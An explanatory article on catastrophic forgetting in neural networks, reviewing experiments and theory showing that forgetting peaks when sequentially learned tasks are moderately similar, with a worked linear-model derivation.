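# Why forgetting peaks when sequentially learned tasks are of intermediate similarity

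## Sequential training, forgetting and task similarity

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an ability a neural network has already learned when the same network is trained on something else. Researchers building network models of human memory described it around 1990, and it remains the central difficulty of continual learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn tasks one after another. How much a network forgets depends partly on how the old and new tasks are related. In several experiments and mathematical models, forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar, and milder when they are nearly identical or have nothing in common.

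The relation also matters for AI safety, because developers try to make language models forget unwanted behaviour by training them further.

### Features, heads and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An input, say the pixels of a photograph, enters at one end. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The layers before the last, together called the body, turn the input into a list of intermediate quantities, the features, such as how strongly a photograph shows fur or wheels. The last layer, the head, combines the features into an output. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the whole network as

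f(x) = Σ θ_μ g_μ(w; x),

where g_μ is the value of feature number μ for the input x, w stands for the weights of the body, and θ_μ is the weight the head gives to that feature. In a network that separates cats from trucks, the fur feature might have a head weight of +2 and the wheel feature −2. Real features are seldom so easy to name. As Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a network can also represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, at the cost of some noise whenever a later layer reads one of them.

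Gradient descent, the standard way of setting the weights, repeats a small correction many thousands of times. Each time, it computes the network's output for an example, compares it with the right answer, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 where the answer is 1, and the fur feature has the value 0.5 on this photograph. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, the head weight for fur rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. The head weight for the wheel feature does not change, because that feature has the value 0 here.

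Each correction is based only on the current examples. If a network learns task A well and then trains on task B with no further examples from A, every step lowers the error on B, and any change in its performance on A is a side effect.

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 how severe forgetting can be, in an experiment French (1999) recounts in his review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. Their network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 9 + 1, and got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list lose the old one gradually. French traces the difference to the network's single set of shared weights,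 which also gives it its ability to generalize. Networks have grown enormously since, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 review, still describes them as almost completely lacking the human ability to add skills without damaging old ones.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Forgetting is the rise in error on task A that training on task B causes. Transfer is the help that learning A gives to learning B. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, turn both into differences of error. If training switches from A to B at step s, then t steps later

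forgetting = (error on A at step s + t) − (error on A at step s),

transfer = (error on B at step s) − (error on B at step s + t).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has an error of 0.02 on A and 0.50 on B when training switches from A to B. After 1,000 steps on B, the error is 0.17 on A and 0.10 on B. Forgetting, the rise in error on A, is 0.15, and transfer, the fall in error on B, is 0.40. Both figures depend on when they are measured. After another 1,000 steps, the error on A might have risen further or partly fallen back. Forgetting can also be negative, when training on B improves performance on A.

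The transfer formula only approximates how much learning A helps with B, because a network that had never seen A would also have improved on B. A stricter measure compares the two networks' errors on B after the same number of training steps. If a fresh network reaches an error of 0.25 after 1,000 steps, learning A first lowered the error by 0.15. Lee and colleagues chose the simpler version because the comparison requires further choices, such as how to set the fresh network's starting weights. Experiments on image classifiers usually measure forgetting as lost accuracy in percentage points, and many report "backward transfer", which is forgetting with the sign reversed.

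These quantities all describe the network's outputs, not what its weights still hold. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly. Later studies found cases where the weights had lost information too.

### The expected curve and the observed one

Forgetting peaks when tasks are of intermediate similarity, although one might expect it to fall steadily as tasks become more alike. A network that has learned task A has weights that solve A, and training on task B moves them towards a solution to B. For similar tasks the two solutions are close together, so the weights move only a short way, and for identical tasks they don't need to move at all.

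Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, express this intuition mathematically. They consider tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) error surfaces, each learned in a single pass through its data, and measure forgetting by how much further the weights end up from an earlier task's solution. They derive an upper limit on expected forgetting. The squared distance between two tasks' solutions has a non-negative coefficient in that limit, so moving the tasks apart can never lower it. They also trained small networks on sequences of six tasks, varying how far the last task differed from the first, and found more forgetting when the two were less similar. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, backward transfer (which is more negative when more is forgotten) fell from +0.64 to −4.51 to −5.46 percentage points as the share of reshuffled pixel positions rose from 0 to 40% to 100%.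 On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of photographs in 100 categories, it fell from −22.35 to −23.68 to −26.53 as the share of mismatched categories rose by the same steps.

Yet Ramasesh and colleagues had found that image classifiers forget most when tasks are of intermediate similarity, and Lee and colleagues reproduced the effect in two-layer networks. Neither extreme causes much forgetting. If B is identical to A, training on B is more practice at A. If B relies on features that A's inputs never activate, training on B changes weights that play no part in A's answers, like the wheel weight in the cat example. The argument from distance fails in this second case, because moving the weights a long way causes forgetting only if it changes the outputs for A's inputs.

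Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bound on forgetting cannot capture such a peak. The bound rises with the distance between tasks, but actual forgetting could rise and then fall beneath it. Their experiments may not include very dissimilar tasks either, since ten new categories of photograph probably still depend on many of the features used for the old ones.

### Teacher-student models

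Researchers cannot set the similarity of two photograph-based tasks exactly, but they can in a teacher-student model, where the tasks are artificial. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights. Researchers feed it random inputs and treat its outputs as the right answers, which a second network, the student, trains to reproduce. A second teacher supplies task B. The teachers' weights define the tasks, so researchers set the similarity by choosing those weights.

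In the simplest case that Lee and colleagues study, each teacher has one hidden unit. The unit's incoming weights form an arrow in the space of inputs, and the similarity of the tasks is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they coincide, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. The student has two hidden units, enough to copy both teachers, so any forgetting comes from the course of training, not from a lack of capacity. Every step uses a new random input, so there is no gap between performance on the training data and performance on fresh data. The set-up is simple enough that equations can predict the student's error at every moment of training, and the predictions agreed closely with simulated networks that had 10,000 inputs. However, the set-up is less realistic because random noise has none of the structure of images or text.

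### Shared and separate heads

A network that learns two tasks may have one head for both or a head for each. Lee and colleagues give their student separate heads. When training switches from task A to task B, A's head stays fixed and a new one starts learning B, so any forgetting comes from changes in the shared body. Ramasesh and colleagues also use separate heads, for two tasks made by splitting CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, into two sets of five. The new head starts from random weights, which can add to forgetting. They found that training it alone for a few passes through the data, before letting the body change, reduced forgetting of the old task with no apparent loss of performance on the new one.

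Separate heads only work if something identifies the task whenever the network is in use. Ramasesh and colleagues also built a setup where nothing identifies the task. The network sorts photographs into broad groups such as aquatic mammals and fruit. It trains on dolphins and apples in task A, then on whales and oranges in task B, and the groups stay the same. Both tasks share a single head, so training on B can disrupt what the network learned from A in the head as well as in the body. Language models are normally in this position because they produce all their text through the same output layer.

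### Unrelated tasks and opposed tasks

Swimming and driving in France both differ from driving in Britain, but only driving in France is likely to spoil the habits of someone who learned to drive in Britain. Swimming has almost nothing to do with driving. Driving in France uses the same skills and involves the same sights, such as an oncoming car or a roundabout, but some of those sights require the opposite response.

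The literature on networks has the same ambiguity. Unrelated tasks share no features, so training on one does not change the outputs for the other. Opposed tasks use the same features but require contradictory outputs. Suppose task A is to accept red apples and reject green ones. An unrelated task B would be to check grey X-ray images for cracks, and an opposed one would be to accept green apples and reject red ones.

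Masip and colleagues capture the distinction in a small solvable model. They define a feature's contribution to a task as the average, over all inputs, of the feature's value multiplied by the right answer. Redness contributes positively in the first apple task and negatively in the reversed task. When B activates none of A's features, the correction to each of those features is exactly zero, which is the best case for A. The worst case is when B strongly activates A's features together but their contributions have changed sign.

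Their analysis adds two qualifications to the best case. First, many training recipes include weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights slightly, so unused features fade during B. Second, a feature has to be inactive during B to be preserved, and being useless for B is not enough. If the images of cracks were in colour, redness would vary from one to the next, and training could alter the redness feature even though it carried no information about cracks.

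### Where similarity lies

Two tasks can be similar in their inputs, in the features the network extracts from them, or in the readout, which is how the head turns features into outputs. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference between features and readout, which later work treats formally. Sorting handwritten digits into odd and even and sorting them into "up to 4" and "above 4" can rely on the same features, since both require recognizing the digit, but the readouts differ. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout. Tasks with similar inputs don't necessarily share features or a readout. For example, naming the animal in a photograph and judging whether the photograph is in focus may use the same pictures but have few features in common.

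Feature similarity also depends partly on the network. In the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues, a network whose first task required telling animals from objects came to represent the two differently, which training on animals alone did not require. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, distinguish similarity in the raw sequence of data, similarity that results from cutting the sequence into tasks, and similarity inside the learner. They let a teacher's weights drift along a smooth path and cut the same path into coarser or finer tasks. The finer cut changed which stretches of the path the student retained. A claim that forgetting peaks at "intermediate similarity" therefore means little unless we know how similarity was measured.

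### Training regimes and network size

In lazy training the hidden features barely change, and the network fits each task through small adjustments to its initial weights. Doan and colleagues analysed this regime and, according to Lee and colleagues, found that forgetting grows as tasks become more similar. In rich training the hidden features change substantially to suit the task. Lee and colleagues study the rich regime, and their explanation of the peak depends on it.

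An overparameterized network has many more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training data. Such a network can fit the entire sequence of tasks, as Korte and colleagues observe, so when it forgets task A, the cause is the path that training took through the weights.

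## Experiments on image classifiers and people

Before anyone reported a peak, researchers had compared forgetting across related and unrelated tasks. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on one task and then on the same task in a new format, a similar task or a dissimilar one. The best activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, depended on how the two tasks were related. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) tested whether the differences between neighbouring tasks in a sequence correlated with the errors networks made at the end. In some cases there was no correlation, and in others networks made fewer errors when neighbouring tasks differed more. These results don't fit well with the idea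 that dissimilarity causes forgetting.

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues then found that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, and they presented a fuller version of the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021. They used small image classifiers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to today's much larger models.

The experiments used three network designs. VGG is a plain stack of layers, in this case ten layers grouped into five stages. ResNet adds shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. In DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. A result that holds for all three is less likely to be specific to one design.

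In the split CIFAR-10 experiment, the first task was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other splits of the ten categories. Each network trained on each task until it fitted the training photographs perfectly, typically after 30 passes through the data. After training on the second task, accuracy on the first, where guessing would score 20%, fell from 87% to 48% in DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in ResNet and from 80% to 59% in VGG.

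Networks also forgot in the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the broad groups stayed the same and only the kinds of photograph within them changed.

### Which layers forget

Ramasesh and colleagues traced most of the forgetting to the layers near the output. They first used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers represent the same photographs. For each layer, CKA tabulates how similar the layer's activity is for every pair of photographs, and then it compares the two tables. A layer whose units had merely swapped roles would therefore still score 1. The researchers fed the first task's photographs to each network before and after it trained on the second task, and used CKA to compare each layer's activity at the two times. Layers near the input scored high, which means they had hardly changed, but the score dropped markedly in the layers near the output.

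CKA shows that the upper layers changed, and two further experiments tested whether this mattered for forgetting. In the first, the researchers froze the lowest layers after the first task and trained only the rest on the second. The networks learned the second task almost as well as without freezing, so the low-level features from the first task worked for both. In the other, they trained on both tasks as usual and then reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the top layers restored much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number of bottom layers.

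When the researchers measured how far each stage's weights had moved, they found no sign that the last layers had moved more, and by one measure those layers had moved less. A small change in weights can evidently do a lot of damage in one part of a network and little in another.

The researchers compared the main directions of activity for the two sets of photographs to see what had changed in the upper layers. Activity in a layer with 100 units can vary in 100 directions, but three to seven directions captured 80% of the variation in the final layer. After the second task, the first task's photographs produced activity along much the same directions as the second task's photographs, instead of along their original ones. The researchers call this the erasure of the first task's subspace.

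Much of the information about the first task nevertheless survived elsewhere in the networks. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activity of all layers in the networks that had forgotten. It reached 76% on the first task in ResNet and 79% in VGG, each about one point below the accuracy before forgetting. In DenseNet it reached 80%, against 87% before. The same procedure on untrained networks reached only 42% to 54%, so the result did not come merely from the large number of activations available to the classifier. The classifier relied more on earlier layers than it did in networks that had not forgotten. Retraining also suggested that information had survived. A ResNet trained for 90 passes on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 on the first again was more accurate on the first task than one trained on it for all 270 passes.

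Across roughly a tenfold range in the number of weights, wider networks were more accurate on each task but lost nearly the same share of that accuracy to forgetting.

Methods that reduce forgetting all kept the upper layers more stable. Replay, which mixes some of the old examples into the new training, led the upper layers to represent the two tasks along separate directions. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, which penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task, led the tasks to share directions. A network can therefore keep its first task either by reusing its features for the second or by representing the two separately, and these correspond to the two ends of the similarity curve.

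### The similarity puzzle

The reuse of lower layers suggests that similar tasks should cause less forgetting, and in one set of experiments they did. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks to tell ships from trucks. Some then learned to tell planes from cars, and others cats from horses. The networks that learned planes and cars forgot less. When the first task was to tell cats from horses, a second task with deer and dogs caused less forgetting than one with ships and trucks.

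The pattern reversed when the networks first learned four categories at once (deer, dogs, ships and trucks). After they then learned to tell planes from cars, they forgot the similar categories, ships and trucks, more than deer and dogs. When the second task was cats against horses, they forgot deer and dogs more. These results held across the three network designs, except that in VGG the results for trucks resembled those for the animals.

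Experiments on CIFAR-100 photographs showed the same reversed pattern. In an example from the 2020 version, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on six broad groups, including medium mammals, small mammals and large carnivores. They then changed the species in the medium and small mammal groups, replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons, and hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels. Of the four unchanged groups, the network lost the most accuracy on large carnivores.

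They also ran both versions on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a bigger ResNet. The table gives the accuracy lost on the first task, in percentage points.

| First task | Second task | Loss on animals | Loss on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animals | 10 other animals | 8.9 | – |
| 10 animals | 10 objects | 18.3 | – |
| 10 objects | 10 other objects | – | 28.8 |
| 10 objects | 10 animals | – | 37.2 |
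| 10 animals and 10 objects | 10 other animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| 10 animals and 10 objects | 10 other objects | 20.6 | 23.3 |

In the first four rows, the network loses about nine points less after the similar second task than after the dissimilar one. In the last two rows, the similar categories lose two or three points more, which is about the size of the margins of error. The ImageNet reversal is therefore weak evidence on its own. A mixed first task also protected objects but not animals. Objects lost 37.2 points after a second task with animals when the network had first learned only objects, and 15.3 when it had learned both. Animals lost 18.3 points after a second task with objects when the network had first learned only animals, and 20.6 when it had learned both. Accuracy among ten categories is not strictly comparable with accuracy among twenty, but that alone is unlikely to explain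 the 22-point difference for objects.

### Similarity as the network represents it

The two patterns are compatible if forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, because feature similarity depends on what the first task required. In a network trained only to separate ships from trucks, photographs of cats and cars activate much the same features. Both possible second tasks are therefore very similar to the first, and the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. A network that has learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together has also had to tell animals from vehicles. Its features for planes and cars overlap partly with those for ships and trucks and hardly at all with those for deer and dogs. Learning planes and cars therefore causes near-peak forgetting of ships and trucks but less forgetting of deer and dogs.

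Ramasesh and colleagues turned this idea into a number they could measure. For any two photographs x and x′, they multiply the value of each feature on one by its value on the other and add up the products:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′).

Suppose a network has only two features, fur and wheels. A cat photograph with the values (2, 0) and a horse photograph with the values (1, 0) have an overlap of 2. The cat and a truck with the values (0, 2) have an overlap of 0. Doing this for every pair made up of one photograph from each task gives a table of overlaps, Θ₁₂. The tables Θ₁₁ and Θ₂₂ do the same within each task. The measure, which the researchers call trace overlap, is

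trace overlap = Tr(Θ₁₂Θ₁₂ᵀ) / √[Tr(Θ₁₁Θ₁₁ᵀ) · Tr(Θ₂₂Θ₂₂ᵀ)].

Tr(ΘΘᵀ) is the sum of the squares of all the entries in Θ. Trace overlap is therefore 0 when no feature responds to both tasks, and 1 when the two sets of photographs produce the same pattern of features. It works like CKA, except that CKA compares two sets of features on the same photographs, while trace overlap compares two sets of photographs on the same features.

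The researchers' measurements of the networks from the puzzle fitted their explanation. After a two-category first task, animals and objects both overlapped very strongly with that task, but after a four-category first task, the two had become clearly different. The researchers also built a simplified model with frozen features, in which a network cannot forget a task whose features don't overlap with those of the new task.

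### The "other" category and the blended photographs

If forgetting depends on the features a network has learned, then changing those features should change how much it forgets, even when the tasks stay the same. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this with a network that learned airplanes against automobiles and then deer against dogs. In one version, they added a third category, "other", to the first task, with random photographs from the six CIFAR-10 categories that neither task used. The network never saw a deer or a dog during the first task, but it had to learn features that set airplanes and automobiles apart from everything else. Both the trace overlap between the two tasks and the amount of forgetting fell in all three designs.

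This is close to a causal test because the second task is identical in both versions. But the extra category also gives the network more photographs to learn from and a harder first problem, and either might make its knowledge more robust.

To measure forgetting along a continuous scale of similarity, which none of the experiments so far had done, the researchers blended photographs with mixup, a standard technique that overlays two images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. They first trained a network on two categories plus "other", so that it would treat the second task as dissimilar. They then blended the second task's photographs with photographs from the first. A blend of 80% deer and 20% airplane, for example, shows a deer with a faint airplane over it. Trace overlap changed steadily with the proportions of the blend, as it should if blending controls similarity.

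Forgetting was worst between the two extremes. The researchers place the peak at a mixing fraction of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means only second-task photographs and 1 means only first-task photographs. However, their formula for the blend defines the fraction the other way round, which would put the peak near the first task instead. If the first definition is right, adding a little of the old task to the new photographs caused more forgetting than adding none, even though the network was in a sense seeing some of its old material again.

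This is the most direct evidence for the peak in image classifiers, but it has two weaknesses. Overlaid photographs do not resemble any natural task, so the curve could have a different shape for a sequence of real categories. Blending also changes the images and labels together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similar features from that of similar outputs.

### Older work on people

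Psychologists had proposed a curve of this shape for human memory in the 1920s. They were studying retroactive interference, the human counterpart of catastrophic forgetting, in experiments where people learned one list, then a second, and then tried to recall the first. According to the Skaggs–Robinson hypothesis, named after E. B. Skaggs and E. S. Robinson, people recall the first list best when the second is nearly identical to it. Recall is worst when the lists are moderately similar, and partly recovers as they become unrelated.

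Charles Osgood argued in *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (1949) that a single scale of similarity combines two separate ones when the lists consist of word pairs: how similar the cues are, and how similar the responses are. Osgood plotted interference and facilitation as a surface over these two scales. If the cues stay the same and the responses change, the second list interferes with the first. This interference is greatest when the responses are opposites, so the worst forgetting is at a corner of the surface. If the responses stay the same and the cues change, learning the second list helps, and it helps more the closer the cues are. If the cues have nothing in common, there is little effect either way. Whether an experiment finds the most forgetting at intermediate similarity depends on how it changes cues and responses together.

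### People and networks on the same task

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, trained people and neural networks on task A, then task B, and then retested them on A. Participants learned where six plants grow on a planet, shown on screen as a ring. Each plant had one location in summer and another in winter. Within a task, a fixed rule linked the two. For example, every plant's winter location might be 120° clockwise from its summer one. On each trial, participants gave the summer location, saw the right answer, and then gave the winter location. Anyone who had worked out the rule could therefore give the right winter location without memorizing it.

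Task B used six new plants, and nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. For one group the rule stayed the same, for a second it shifted by 30° (the near condition), and for a third by 180° (the far condition). Tasks A and B lasted 120 trials each. In the retest on A, participants saw the right answers for summer but not for winter, so they could not relearn the rule. The analysis covered 305 people from an original sample and a replication, with 103 in the same-rule group and 101 in each of the others. The researchers also trained a small linear network with one hidden layer for each person, on the same trials in the same order. The networks started with small weights, which produces rich training.

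Transfer was greater when the rules were more similar. The researchers measured it as the change in winter accuracy between the end of task A and the start of task B. The far group lost the most accuracy at the switch, and their errors were spread widely around the ring, as if they were starting again. The near group lost less, and their errors were biased towards the old rule.

Interference, by contrast, was greater in the near group. The researchers estimated how likely each learner was to use task B's rule when they came back to task A's plants, and people in the near group were more likely to do so than people in the far group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.08 to 0.31). The difference was larger in the networks, which applied the new rule to the old plants throughout in the near condition and went back to the old rule without any interference in the far condition. In the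 near condition, the networks reused the directions of hidden activity established during task A, whereas in the far condition they used a new set at right angles to them.

A short calculation helps explain why the far rule gets its own directions. A network's answer for one plant consists of four numbers, the coordinates of its summer location followed by those of its winter location. Take a plant whose summer location is (1, 0). With a rule of 120°, its winter location is (−0.5, 0.87), so the full answer is (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87). If the rule shifts by 180°, the answer becomes (1, 0, 0.5, −0.87). The two answers are identical in summer and opposite in winter, so the two halves cancel and the cosine between the answers is 0. For any shift δ, the cosine is (1 + cos δ)/2, which is 0.93 for a 30° shift and 0.5 for a 90° shift. For a linear network, the far rule's answers therefore have as little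 in common with the old ones as those of an unrelated task, even though the far rule looks like the most contradictory one possible.

The study's results are consistent with a peak in interference, but it does not measure one directly. The researchers could score interference only in the near and far groups, because someone in the same-rule group who "switches" to task B's rule is still using the right one. Interference was lower in the far group than in the near group. An identical rule cannot cause interference of this kind, so it must rise from zero between the same-rule and near conditions, but there is no way to tell whether it is highest at 30°, 60° or 90°.

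The measure also differs from forgetting defined as a rise in error, because using the wrong rule produces an error of only 30° in the near group but 180° in the far group. A person in the far group who used the new rule on one trial in six would make the same average error as a person in the near group who used it on every trial. Finally, the researchers excluded people who had failed to learn task B, and these came mostly from the near group (21 people, against 7 from the far group). If some of them had kept using the old rule, excluding them would raise the near group's measured interference.

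### Lumpers and splitters

The near group's average combines two patterns of behavior. When people in the group returned to task A, 38 of the 80 mostly used the new rule and the other 42 mostly used the old one. Holton and colleagues call the first set of people lumpers and the second splitters, terms Charles Darwin used for two kinds of taxonomist. They then trained networks on the near condition, using small starting weights to produce rich training and larger ones to produce lazy training. The rich networks resembled the lumpers, and the lazy networks resembled the splitters.

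| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the switch to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy on a task A plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers were better than splitters at applying the rule to new plants, both within task A and at the switch to task B. They were worse at remembering the summer locations, which they could not work out from a rule, so they had not simply paid more attention. They were also worse at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (76% correct, versus 90% for splitters). At the retest, the rich networks used the new rule every time, while the lazy networks used it only about a fifth of the time. The directions of hidden activity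 for the two tasks were less than 1° apart in the rich networks and about 75° apart in the lazy networks.

The resemblance is informative, but it is limited because the researchers chose the networks' starting weights to reproduce the human division, and many mechanisms could lead to the same behaviour in people. They compared some alternatives, including replay, elastic weight consolidation and separate modules, and judged that lazy networks came closest to the splitters because both avoided interference and generalized poorly. They also note that further work is needed to establish whether a given person lumps or splits consistently.

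### Recurrent networks on the same task

Two papers from one group have since used this task to study recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves over several steps. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) describe nearly the same experiments, so they count as one study. The researchers compared a single network of 50 units with a modular network of two separate groups of 25, one for task A's plants and the other for task B's. Each type had a single shared head. They trained each type on the 305 trial sequences from the study of people, using five different scales of starting weights, for about 3,050 networks in all.

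The single and modular networks behaved much alike with large starting weights. With small ones, the single network showed considerable interference and the modular one very little. However, the researchers had helped the modular network by sending each plant to the right group of units. When they sent every plant to both groups, the benefit of modularity shrank.

The single network matters more for the similarity curve, and its results depend on the measure. In their earlier paper, Korte and colleagues found that the network applied task B's rule to task A's plants most often in the near condition, as people did. Their later paper describes this interference as large in both the near and far conditions. Both papers report that, with the smallest starting weights, accuracy on task A fell most in the far condition. One would expect the two measures to disagree in this way, because using the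 wrong rule produces an error of 30° in the near condition and 180° in the far condition.

This result also contrasts with the linear networks of Holton and colleagues, which had no interference in the far condition. Non-linear units alone probably do not explain the contrast, since Holton and colleagues found the same main effects in networks with a common kind of non-linear unit. The recurrent networks differed in other ways, including how they processed each trial, and the experiments do not show which difference mattered. Like the study of people, these experiments used no shift between 30° and 180°, where a peak would have to appear.

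## Why a linear model forgets most at partial overlap

Even a model with no hidden layers, trained on one example from each task, forgets most when the tasks are moderately similar, and a few lines of algebra show why.

The model is a list of weights, w. Its output for an input x is the dot product w·x, which multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x and adds up the products. Task A is to give the right answer for one input, x₁, and task B is to give the right answer for another, x₂. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is θ, so x₁·x₂ = cos θ. The right answers are w*·x₁ and w*·x₂, where w* is a fixed list of weights, so w = w* solves both tasks.

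Training starts on A with all weights at zero. Each gradient descent update is a multiple of the current input, so the weights move along x₁ until the output for x₁ equals the correct answer, y₁ = w*·x₁. At that point w = y₁x₁.

To find out how wrong the model now is on B, split x₂ into a part along x₁ and a part along u, the unit vector perpendicular to x₁ in the plane that contains both inputs:

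x₂ = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · u.

The right answer for x₂ is therefore cos θ · y₁ + sin θ · (w*·u). The model outputs only cos θ · y₁, because its weights have no component along u yet, so its error on B is sin θ · (w*·u).

Training on B moves the weights along x₂ by exactly this amount, which removes the error. The move also shifts the output for x₁, by the same amount multiplied by x₁·x₂, which is cos θ. The output for x₁ was exactly right before, so the squared error on A is now

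forgetting = cos²θ · sin²θ · (w*·u)².

The factor cos²θ is the overlap, which measures how strongly an update for B affects A's output. The other factor, sin²θ · (w*·u)², is the model's remaining error on B when training switches from A to B. If x₂ turns away from x₁ within a fixed plane, (w*·u)² stays the same and only scales the curve. If w* has length 1, (w*·u)² is at most 1, and the table shows this worst case, where w* points along u.

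| Angle between the inputs | Overlap, cos²θ | Remaining error, sin²θ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.0625 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 75° | 0.067 | 0.933 | 0.0625 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Overlap and remaining error add up to 1 here, and the product of two such numbers is largest when both are a half.

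For example, let x₁ = (1, 0) and w* = (1, 1), so the correct output for A is 1 and training on A ends at w = (1, 0). If x₂ lies 15° from x₁, the error on B is 0.26 when training switches to B. The weights then move 0.26 along x₂, nearly all of it in the direction of x₁, and the output for A rises from 1 to 1.25. If x₂ lies 75° away, the error on B is 0.97 and the weights move almost four times as far, but only about a quarter of that move is in the direction of x₁, so the output for A again rises to 1.25. At 45° it rises to 1.5. The weights move further as the tasks become less similar, which is the premise of the argument from distance, but forgetting rises and then falls.

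The model could have learned B without forgetting any of A. Moving from (1, 0) straight along u to (1, 1) would have solved B without changing its answer on A. But that move has length 1, and gradient descent takes the shorter move along x₂, which has length sin θ.

### Tasks with many examples

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed the same kind of model for tasks with any number of examples. They assume that the model has more weights than any single task needs, that the inputs are bounded in size, that one w* of length at most 1 solves every task, and that training on each task continues until its error is zero.

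Under these assumptions, gradient descent stops at the solution nearest to its starting point. Each round of training therefore projects the weights perpendicularly onto the set of all weights that solve the current task. Since w* belongs to every such set, no round can move the weights further from w*. In the 45° example, training on B makes the model forget part of A, raising the error on A from 0 to 0.25, while the distance to w*, which solves both tasks, falls from 1 to 0.71.

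When tasks have many examples, a single angle cannot describe how they are related. The inputs of each task span a set of directions, and Evron and colleagues compare two such sets by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Two adjacent walls of a room both contain the vertical line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0°. Their second is the angle at which the walls meet, usually 90°.

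Suppose training alternates between A and B for k rounds in all, ending with B. The lemma for two tasks limits forgetting, F, to

F ≤ ½ · maxᵢ { (cos²θᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − cos²θᵢ) },

where the θᵢ are the principal angles other than 0°. After one round on each task, k is 2 and the expression in braces is cos²θ · sin²θ, as in the table. The ½ appears because F is the average error over both tasks, and the error on B has just reached zero. The peak is therefore 1/8 where the table has 1/4. The limit is tight: if the inputs are suitably scaled, some choice of w* reaches it exactly. Because the formula takes a maximum, the direction closest to 45° sets the limit after a single pass, however well the other directions line up.

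The same paper proves that the linear model forgets nothing, for every set of answers that the assumptions allow, exactly when each principal angle is 0° or 90°. Forgetting therefore requires a principal angle between those values, which tasks of intermediate similarity may not have. Suppose A's inputs use features 1 and 2, and B's use features 2 and 3. The tasks share half their features, which most measures would count as intermediate, but the principal angles are 0° and 90°, so training on B doesn't change the model's answers on A.

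Evron and colleagues note that their result agrees with the low forgetting that Ramasesh and colleagues observed for very similar and very different tasks. They also liken it to the peak in forgetting in Lee and colleagues' teacher-student networks, though the two models define similarity differently.

### Repeated tasks and long sequences

The worst angle is 45° only if the model sees each task once. If training cycles through the two tasks repeatedly, the worst angle satisfies sin²θ = 1/k, where k is the number of times the model has trained on a task, counting both tasks. The worst angle is 45° after one cycle, 30° after two and about 18° after five, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

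If there is only one angle between the tasks, each round after the first multiplies the distance between the weights and w* by the cosine of that angle. At 45° the cosine is 0.71, so the weights soon get close to w*, where neither task has any error. At 15° it is 0.97, so each round corrects very little, and the model takes many rounds to learn the small difference between A and B. On the table's scale, forgetting at 45° falls from 0.25 after one cycle to 0.001 after five, while at 15° it falls only from 0.063 to 0.036. Nearly identical tasks therefore cause little forgetting at first, but it lasts the longest. Forgetting at the worst angle also shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/k, so a model that keeps returning to two compatible tasks eventually learns both.

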